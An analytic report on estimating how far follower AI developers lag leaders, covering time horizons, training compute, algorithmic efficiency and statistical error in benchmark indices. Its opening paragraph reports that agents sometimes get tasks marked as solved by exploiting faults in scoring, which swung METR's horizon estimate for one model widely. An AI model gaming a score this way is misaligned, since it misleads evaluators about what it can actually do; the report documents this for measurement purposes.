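Agents sometimes get a task marked as solved by exploiting a fault in the scoring. METR's software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or more than 18 months at a four-month doubling time. If leader and follower cheat at different rates, the scoring rule could determine which of them comes out ahead.

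The harness, meaning the software and tools that connect a model to its tasks, has a smaller effect. When METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to the British-built Inspect, it ran several models on the original tasks with both:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude's lead, at 89 days per doubling | 33 days | 95 days |

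Part of this difference is random, since results vary between runs. But METR found that o3 did better under Vivaria by more than chance would explain. On the enlarged suite, o3's two estimates were only three minutes apart.

### Errors in the human times

METR's measurements of how long tasks take people are also open to question. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people and that they weren't a representative sample. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors don't know the project as well as an employee would.

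*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The lag depends only on the ratio of two horizons, so an error that multiplies both by 2.3 cancels out, but one that grows with task length doesn't. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, the long tasks would really be longer than METR thinks, and the leader's advantage would be larger. ErnestScribbler couldn't check for this bias without more data from METR.

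### Tasks that need judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

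In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged that none of the designs were useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, so a follower may catch up on that work first and stay behind on work whose quality is a matter of judgement. The evaluation-design task can't yet show whether that has happened, because it can't separate a leader from a follower when neither produces a useful design.

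## How is a lead expressed in training compute?

Benchmark scores, ratings and time horizons measure what a model can do. Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), measures what its developer spent on it. For an ordinary language model it is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only that fraction counts.

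Analysts can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the hours of chip use by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed the run achieved. Meta published most of the inputs for Llama 3-70B, but Epoch AI still got different estimates: 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the first method and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from the hardware method.

### Effective compute

Two developers can spend the same compute and get different results, because one has better training methods or better data. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which a developer's methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability, relative to some reference method. Multiplying it by training compute gives effective compute:

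effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

A developer that spends 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Such efficiency gains are called "algorithmic", which is a little misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of them may come from better data.

An early measurement of this kind comes from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months.

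### Turning a capability gap into a compute factor

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. These techniques improve scores on different benchmarks, so the researchers converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain":

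1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step needs a scaling curve, which shows how scores rise when a developer trains larger models in the same way. Without a full curve, the researchers often settled for a lower limit on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

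The compute equivalent of a lead depends heavily on the benchmark. Training a model on examples of people following instructions improved its results on instruction-following tests more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but didn't improve its results on many other language tests. Expressing a whole lead in compute therefore requires a broad measure of capability.

Ho and colleagues provide one in the paper behind the ECI. They relate a model's capability C to its training compute F by

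C = k ln F + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the small and large models of each generation in the same way. The average was 0.168. A follower whose capability is lower by ΔC would need e^(ΔC/k) times its compute to catch up, if nothing else about its training changed.

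k converts to about 4 points on the ECI's scale, so ten times the compute adds about 9 points. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points, which is equivalent to about 7 times the compute. However, the three Llama generations give different values of k, and the estimate is 5 times the compute with the highest value and 16 times with the lowest.

### Spending on a model, capability and total resources

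People often quote a compute ratio without making clear what it compares. These three can have very different sizes:

| What the ratio compares | Example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spent on two models | GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 11 |
| Compute equivalent of the capability gap | GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 1.6 |
| Developers' total spending on compute in 2025 | Anthropic, and MiniMax and Z.ai combined | More than 10 |

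GPT-5's lead of 1.8 ECI points is equivalent to using only 1.6 times as much compute. This is consistent with the elevenfold difference in spending only if Moonshot's methods in January 2026 were about seven times as efficient as those OpenAI used for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

The figures for total spending come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Most of an AI developer's compute goes into experiments rather than the final training run. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A follower with a tenth of the leader's resources could therefore match the leader's largest training run by taking compute away from finding better methods and serving users.

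The 16-fold American advantage estimated by the think tank IFP is also a ratio of total resources, so it doesn't measure how much compute went into any particular pair of models.

### From a compute ratio to months

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. It can match the leader's current model once the compute needed for that level of capability has fallen tenfold. If the leader has R times as much compute, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then

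wait in years = ln R / ln r

Choosing r is difficult because published estimates differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3 for 2012 to 2023. The later paper by Ho and colleagues gives a central estimate of 6. Epoch AI's article on software progress gives a guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, gives 16 or about 60, depending on how the results are averaged.

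The formula assumes that the follower's compute never grows. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the wait falls to ln R / ln(r × g). The last column below uses a growth factor of 4.1. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites this estimate for notable AI models.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with fixed compute | Wait with growing compute |
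|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 25 months | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 15 months | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10× | 12 months | 7 months |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 10 months | 7 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 7 months | 5 months |

The choice of r matters much less when the follower's compute is growing too. The waits in the last column are close to the lags of 4 to 10 months that analysts have found with benchmarks. This agreement only weakly supports the method, because the tenfold ratio is a round number and real ratios vary between pairs of developers.

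IFP converts its 16-fold ratio into 13 months. The first formula gives the same result if compute needs fall about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the six and a half months that IFP subtracts for training on American models' outputs correspond to a fourfold increase in Chinese compute.

Neither formula allows for the time a follower needs to work out the leader's methods and train a model. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

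### Why estimates of efficiency growth differ

The lowest estimate, 3× a year, covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

error = A/N^α + B/D^β

"Algorithmic progress in language models" treats each year of progress as if it had multiplied the number of parameters and the amount of training data by constant factors, and fits those factors to the results. It estimates that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the rates in that interval, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 15 to 48 months to match the leader's current error.

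This model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is a particular weakness when measuring leads because it leaves out a large part of the difference between a leader and a follower. Epoch AI's article, written by someone who worked on the 2024 study, calls the assumption clearly false and reports a criticism that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

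Other estimates seem to support the lower figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and another estimate of about 3×. But the 3× estimate is based on the falling price of using open models, not the cost of training them.

The 6× estimate includes some of the gains from post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Its value of k comes from just 12 Llama models. Using only the Llama 2 models would give 4× a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models would give 20×. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

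MIRI's figures are higher partly because they measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has first reached it. Frontier progress is how much further the leader could get with the same compute. Catch-up progress can be faster because followers know the capability is achievable, can learn how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how long a follower needs to match an existing model, but not for estimating when it could overtake the leader.

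*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures catch-up at several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. By these fits, the compute needed fell about 9-fold a year for a score of 20 and about 30,000-fold a year for a score of 45.

The second figure can't be real progress. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, using a very large amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Without that score, the weighted average falls from 57× to about 25×. The article forecasts about 20× for the coming year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×, so 60× is best treated as a high estimate.

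### Efficiency gains can depend on scale

All these rates depend on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small transformers, the design nearly all current language models use, and small LSTMs, an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Most of the smaller improvements made since 2017 saved about the same proportion at every scale the researchers tested, but together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

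Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The benefits of both changes grow with compute. If the estimate is right, developers with more compute have gained more from the same discoveries, and a follower whose compute stays fixed may wait much longer than the formula suggests.

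The evidence for this is still thin. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. But choosing a target was a problem before language models. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the pace of progress in Hernandez and Brown's data could change about tenfold depending on whether the target was easy or hard.

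### Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5

A hard test of the method is to compare two models in Epoch AI's table, xAI's Grok 4 (released on 9 July 2025) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (released on 27 January 2026).

| | Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Epoch AI's confidence in that figure | Speculative | Likely |
| ECI score | 147.4 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with about 1/86 of the compute, 202 days later. If the compute needed for a given score fell 3-fold a year, it would have fallen 1.8-fold in that time, and Moonshot would have needed about four years to make up the 86-fold difference. Even at 60-fold a year, it would have fallen less than tenfold, leaving a factor of 9 unexplained. Comparing only these two models gives a rate of about 3,000-fold a year.

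This is largely because Grok 4 was a poor starting point. OpenAI released GPT-5 29 days later, with a higher score and, on Epoch AI's estimates, less than a seventh of the compute. Methods can't have improved that much in a month. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so a comparison with Grok 4 mostly reflects how much compute xAI used to reach its score.

Starting from GPT-5 gives a more believable result. The sevenfold difference in efficiency between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 arose over 173 days, a rate of about 66× a year. But the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative too. If GPT-5 used half as much compute as estimated, the rate would be only 15× a year.

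Comparing two models from the same developer with similar compute is safer. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 used an estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its V3.2, released in December, used 4.2 × 10²⁴. V3.2 scores 4.3 ECI points higher. With k at 4 points, DeepSeek's methods became 2.8 times as efficient in six months, or about 7× a year. Using the values of k from the three Llama generations gives 5× to 17× a year. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that the 3,000× rate is a poor measure of how fast methods improve.

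### Compute that the estimates leave out

Some apparent efficiency gains may come from compute that the estimates omit. Epoch AI's figures generally cover only pre-training, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That was reasonable when post-training used little compute, but some recent models, including Grok 4, used a lot of compute for post-training. Part of DeepSeek's improvement between R1 and V3.2 could also come from additional post-training that isn't in the estimates.

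Developers can also replace training compute with compute at answering time, by having a model reason at length before it responds. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to use because it wrote many more tokens per answer.

Learning from stronger models' outputs is probably the most important of these explanations for Chinese developers. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations improved it as much as using about ten times the training compute would, at about 2.5% of the original training cost. Epoch AI thinks the gain is several-fold across a broad set of skills and much larger on some individual benchmarks. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs.

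These savings are real for the follower, but the estimate of its compute leaves out the compute the other developer used for the stronger model. The savings also depend on access to that model, so a leader that kept its best models private would slow its followers down even if their own methods were just as good as before.

Epoch AI doubts that followers can fully make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Better methods narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader, and the leader can copy published methods too. Training on the leader's outputs favours the follower, but probably not by a factor of ten.

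### Developers no longer disclose compute

The compute estimates may be badly wrong. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, and Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for it runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a more than fivefold range. Epoch AI labels the estimate for Kimi K2.5 "Likely", which has meant accurate to within a factor of ten in either direction. If Grok 4 used a third of the estimated compute and Kimi K2.5 used twice as much as estimated, the ratio between them would be 14 rather than 86.

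Missing compute figures also bias the estimates of efficiency growth. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and with less compute, but MIRI's analysis left o1 out because there was no good estimate of its compute. Including it would have made progress at that level look slower.

Newer models often have no estimate of training compute. In the table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the compute column is blank for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and every version of Claude Opus 4, as well as for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, the strongest open models in the table. Outsiders can still convert the ECI gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 into an equivalent difference in compute, about fivefold, but they can't check how much compute either developer used.

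## How large is the statistical error in an estimated lag?

Chance can affect an estimated lag in five ways. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, a model may answer the same question differently when asked again, an index includes only some of the possible benchmarks, testers examine only some of the models, and only a few releases a year advance the frontier. Published margins of error usually cover only some of these.

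### The number of questions

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. They are a sample of all the questions of that kind that someone could have written, so a model that would solve 90% of such questions in general will do a little better or worse on these. The typical size of this error is called the standard error. For questions marked right or wrong it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

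where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. At 90% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or 2.1 percentage points. CAISI reports 90.4 ± 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matches the formula. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 4 points here.

GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 ± 1.5 on the same test. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 1.5²) = 2.6 points, so the measured lead is 5 points but the true lead could be from about 0 to 10. The models are barely distinguishable on this test alone, although they are far apart in CAISI's overall scores.

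The formula understates the error for scores near 100%. On a test of 30 mathematics problems, CAISI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 100.0 ± 0.0. The error can't be zero, because a model that solves 90% of such problems would have a 4% chance of getting all 30 right in a single run.

### Randomness between runs

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. With one answer per question, the formula above covers both.

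Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the prediction noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. A second run cuts the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

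Some published intervals include only the prediction noise. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives 95% intervals based on about five runs of each of 19 machine-learning tasks. These intervals show how much a model's average score might change if someone reran the same tasks, but not how much it might change with 19 different ones. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the American standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider range of similar tasks. A claim that one developer is ahead is normally about generalized accuracy.

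### Comparing answers question by question

Models tend to find the same questions hard. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each question:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. The higher it is, the smaller the error.

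CAISI's GPQA Diamond scores correspond to 189 correct answers for GPT-5.5 and 179 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If both models missed five of the same questions, GPT-5.5 would have solved 14 that DeepSeek V4 Pro missed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro would have solved 4 that GPT-5.5 missed. The standard error of the difference would then fall from 2.6 to 2.1 points, and the 95% interval would narrow to between 1 and 9 points.

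Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error of a difference is usually about as large as the error of one model's score. Prediction noise was typically the larger part of the paired error, so averaging over several runs reduces that error a lot. For two models that solve about half of the 164 coding problems in HumanEval, a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging. With both, 2 to 4 points is enough. But pairing requires each model's result on every question, so a reader who has only two published averages can't do it.

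### Questions that are not independent

The formulas so far treat every question as independent, which can understate the standard error when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Miller reports that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, as if the test had only about 1,000 independent questions.

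Repeated answers to one question form a group too, and Miller warns against treating them as independent. CAISI may have done so. It reports 97.1 ± 1.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the 30-problem mathematics test. Those figures match 204 correct answers out of 210, which would be seven runs of the test, with every answer treated as independent. Most of its other mathematics scores fit the same pattern. If all six wrong answers were to the same problem, the standard error would be 2.9 points instead of 1.2.

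Such mistakes seem to be common. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small, so the true errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

### From benchmarks to months

The choice of benchmarks is a further source of error in an index, because a different set could have given a different result. Epoch AI estimates this error by refitting its index to 500 random resamples of the benchmark scores, a method called a bootstrap. A resample may contain some scores several times and omit others. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. The method measures how much the index depends on particular scores, but it can't detect a bias in the whole collection, such as too much mathematics.

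An error in points becomes an error in time when divided by the frontier's rate of progress:

error in months = 12 × error in points / points gained per year

If ECI scores rise by 14 points a year, one point equals about 26 days of progress. In May 2026, Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval is about 11 points wide, or about nine months of progress, which is longer than most estimates of the lag.

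### Why overlapping intervals don't show a tie

The May interval for GPT-5.5, from 155.4 to 165.8, overlaps the one for Kimi K2.6. The overlap does not by itself show that the models could be equally capable, because much of the error is shared. When a refit moves the whole scale up, both scores rise and the gap between them hardly changes.

The interval for GPT-5 shows this most clearly. Epoch AI sets that model's score at 150 by convention, yet the May table gives it an interval from 146.4 to 157.6. For all three models, the upper limit is between 7.6 and 7.7 points above the score, as one would expect if the same shift in the scale caused most of the error.

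By September, Epoch AI was publishing much narrower intervals:

| Model | May score | May interval | September score | September interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 | 150.0 | None |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 151.0 | 149.4–152.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | 155.4–165.8 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |

The scores barely changed, but the intervals for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 no longer overlap. Epoch AI probably now holds its two reference models, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed in every refit, which removes most of the shared error. The new intervals therefore mainly measure the uncertainty in a model's distance from those references. GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, has an interval only 2.3 points wide.

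Wang points out that one error bar per model is not generally enough to compare models, because the error of a difference depends on which two models are compared. It is better to calculate the gap in each refit and publish an interval for the gap.

Epoch AI estimated the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 at 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. If the errors in the May scores had been independent, the interval for the gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 alone would have been about 15 points wide. If scores rise 14 points a year, a gap of 7 to 11 points is a lag of 6.0 to 9.4 months. Epoch AI's headline lag of four months is below that range because it uses a generous rule for when a follower has caught up, which shortens the lag by two months. The choice of rule therefore matters about as much as the sampling error.

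### The interval for Kimi K3

scaling01 calculated a provisional ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI's own score in September was 157.3. The table gives the interval as a lag, counted from the first American model above each score.

| Kimi K3's score | First American model above it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| 154.7 (lower limit) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 7.1 months |
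| 157.3 (best estimate) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| 159.7 (upper limit) | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 2.8 months |

The estimated lag changes in jumps because it depends on when the leader released its models. A small error in the score may not affect the lag, while a slightly larger one adds months. The new score is almost 2 points higher than the provisional one, but the best estimate of the lag is 4.4 months with either.

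Axios contrasted Kimi K3 with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and declared the American lead erased. On this index, the whole interval for the lag is above zero, so Kimi K3 was still behind. But the interval includes lags of more than six months, so this one release doesn't prove that China had narrowed the gap. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, since the table treats the American scores as exact.

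### Lucky record holders

The frontier is the highest of many measured scores, and the model with the highest score is usually a strong model whose score was also raised by chance. The same effect raises the score of the best of several private variants on Arena, but here it happens without anyone selecting a variant.

Lucky scores for the leader make it seem to have reached each level earlier, which lengthens the estimated lag, while lucky scores for the follower shorten it. The two effects cancel out only if both sides have about the same number of strong models and equally noisy scores.

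In September, four American models were within 1.5 points of each other at the top of the ECI, and the two best Chinese models were within 1 point. Suppose the models in each group had the same true score, and each measured score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the four American scores would be 1.5 points too high on average, and the higher of the two Chinese scores would be 0.8 points too high. This would overstate the American lead by 0.7 points, or a little over half a month. The effect is much smaller when one model is clearly better than the rest.

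An estimated lag can also be wrong because a model has not been tested yet. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* charted the lag before GLM-5.2 had an ECI score. Epoch AI later scored GLM-5.2 at 152.0, a point above Kimi K2.6, so the chart had understated the best open model's score by the equivalent of nearly a month of progress.

### Trend lines through a few releases

A trend line averages out luck in individual scores, but few models set records, so its slope is uncertain. Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year since September 2024 comes from 13 releases, whose scores typically fall about 1.2 points above or below the line. A standard regression on those scores gives a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 16 points a year. At those rates, an 8-point gap converts to a lag of between 6 and 7.5 months, even if the gap itself is exact.

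CAISI draws a 95% Working–Hotelling confidence band around each country's trend line. At date t, the band extends above and below the line by

√(2F) × s × √(1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where n is the number of releases, s is their typical distance from the line, the tᵢ are their release dates and t̄ is the average date. F is a constant from statistical tables that depends on n and the confidence level. The band is meant to contain the whole true line, so CAISI rejects any straight trend that leaves it at any point. A pointwise band, which covers the line on only one date at a time, is narrower.

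The band is widest at its ends, and people usually ask about the latest date. For Epoch AI's 13 releases, it extends 0.9 points either way in the middle and 1.6 points, or 1.4 months, at the latest release. If the follower's line were equally uncertain and the two lines' errors were independent, the margin of error on the lag would be about two months either way.

A band also assumes that a straight line through the chosen models describes the trend correctly. In scaling01's forecast, China would match Claude Mythos Preview on 7 March 2027, with a 90% pointwise interval from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. For Moonshot alone, the interval ended on 22 February, before the central date for China as a whole. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the other set of models gives a better forecast.

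### Has the lag shrunk from six months to four?

A reported fall from six months to four has to be larger than the error in the difference between the two lags. If the errors are independent, the test is

z = (lag₁ − lag₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

and z must reach 1.96 for significance at the 5% level. The interval for Epoch AI's average gap implies a standard error of about 1.2 points, or one month. With an error of one month in each lag, z is 2/√2 = 1.4. Chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 16% of the time, and the lag would have to fall by almost three months to pass.

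An analyst can test whether the lag has shrunk by calculating the earlier and later lags in every bootstrap refit and subtracting one from the other. Subtracting could make the test more sensitive because it can cancel errors that the two lags share. If the lag shrinks in at least 97.5% of the refits, the fall is unlikely to come from noise in the benchmark scores.

But the lag also varies from one release to the next, even when the scores are exact. The table uses Epoch AI's September scores for every model that set a record among open models from January 2025 to July 2026.

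| Open model | Release date | First closed model above it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1 | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 28 May 2025 | o1 | 5.3 months |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | 25 July 2025 | o3 | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | o3 | 5.5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | o3 | 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | o3 | 7.5 months |
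| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |

The lag fell by 2.5 months between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which came out 30 days apart. That is about the typical difference between two of the 11 lags, which have a standard deviation of 1.8 months. The average lag rose from 4.9 months in 2025 to 5.3 in 2026, a change well within the error.

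With this much variation, a two-month fall in the average is statistically significant only with at least seven records before the change and seven after it. At the recent pace, seven records take about a year to accumulate. Even then, the test would miss a true two-month fall about half the time. Several of the lags are also measured from the same closed model, so they aren't fully independent and the test needs more than seven records on each side.

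The fall in the lag should also appear on more than one index. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* compared charts based on two indices. The lag seemed to collapse at the end of the chart based on Artificial Analysis's index, but the chart based on the ECI looked quite different.

AISI's estimates of open models' lag in cyber skills fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for recent models, and later tests of Kimi K3 fit this pattern, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The midpoint fell by 2.5 months, but the ranges allow anything from a six-month fall to a one-month rise. They come from matching open models to similar closed ones, so they aren't confidence intervals and can't be used in the test above. The lag most likely fell, but the ranges alone don't establish this.

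## What happens to the measured gap when a benchmark saturates?

Two models can differ a lot in ability and still get almost the same score, if both find the test very easy or very hard. Suppose one imaginary model has 2.7 times another's odds of solving any given task. That is a difference of one logit (a logit is the natural logarithm of the odds), or 174 points on CAISI's scale. On three tests of 60 questions each, the logistic curve then implies:

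| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard for both | 2% | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Matched to the weaker model | 50% | 73% | 23 points | 9 points |
| Very easy for both | 95% | 98% | 3 points | 3 points |

The difference is much larger than chance would explain on the matched test, but no larger than the standard error on the easy test. The easy test would need about 265 questions for a difference of that size to be statistically significant, while the matched test would need only 32.

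Statisticians call the squeezing of scores near the maximum a ceiling effect, and near zero a floor effect. Early results on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, show a floor effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record score of 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which solved one more of the 48 unpublished problems than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI noted that the lead wasn't statistically significant.

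### CAISI's results, benchmark by benchmark

The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's May 2026 evaluation ranges from 0 to 39 points. The table uses the more precise scores from CAISI's July report where they exist. The second-to-last column shows GPT-5.5's odds of success divided by DeepSeek's.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points | Ratio of odds | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
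| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100.0% | 97.1% | 3 | Undefined | Public |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 0 | 1.0 | Public |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 98.7% | 95.7% | 3 | 3.4 | Public |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5% | 90.4% | 5 | 2.3 | Public |
| FrontierScience | 79.0% | 73.5% | 6 | 1.4 | Public |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 81.0% | 73.6% | 7 | 1.5 | Public |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 70.5% | 32% (partly estimated) | 39 | 5.1 | Public |
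| ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% | 33 | 4.4 | Held out |
| PortBench | 78.0% | 43.8% | 34 | 4.5 | Held out |

GPT-5.5 solved 98.1% of the 143 problems in the three mathematics sets, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.3%. If GPT-5.5's odds of solving a problem were 4.5 times DeepSeek's in mathematics too, as they roughly are on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, DeepSeek would have solved about 92%. The ceiling alone would then shrink a gap of 33 points to 6. The actual gap was 2 points, so DeepSeek solved about six more problems than the ceiling can explain. Some of that difference could be luck, but DeepSeek is probably also closer to GPT-5.5 in high-school competition mathematics than in abstract puzzles.

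Near the ceiling, even the ranking of models is unreliable. In July, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on OTIS-AIME, SMT and GPQA Diamond, but trailed it by 19 points on PortBench. CAISI also found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a particular prompt, which is more than the gap between the models on those tests.

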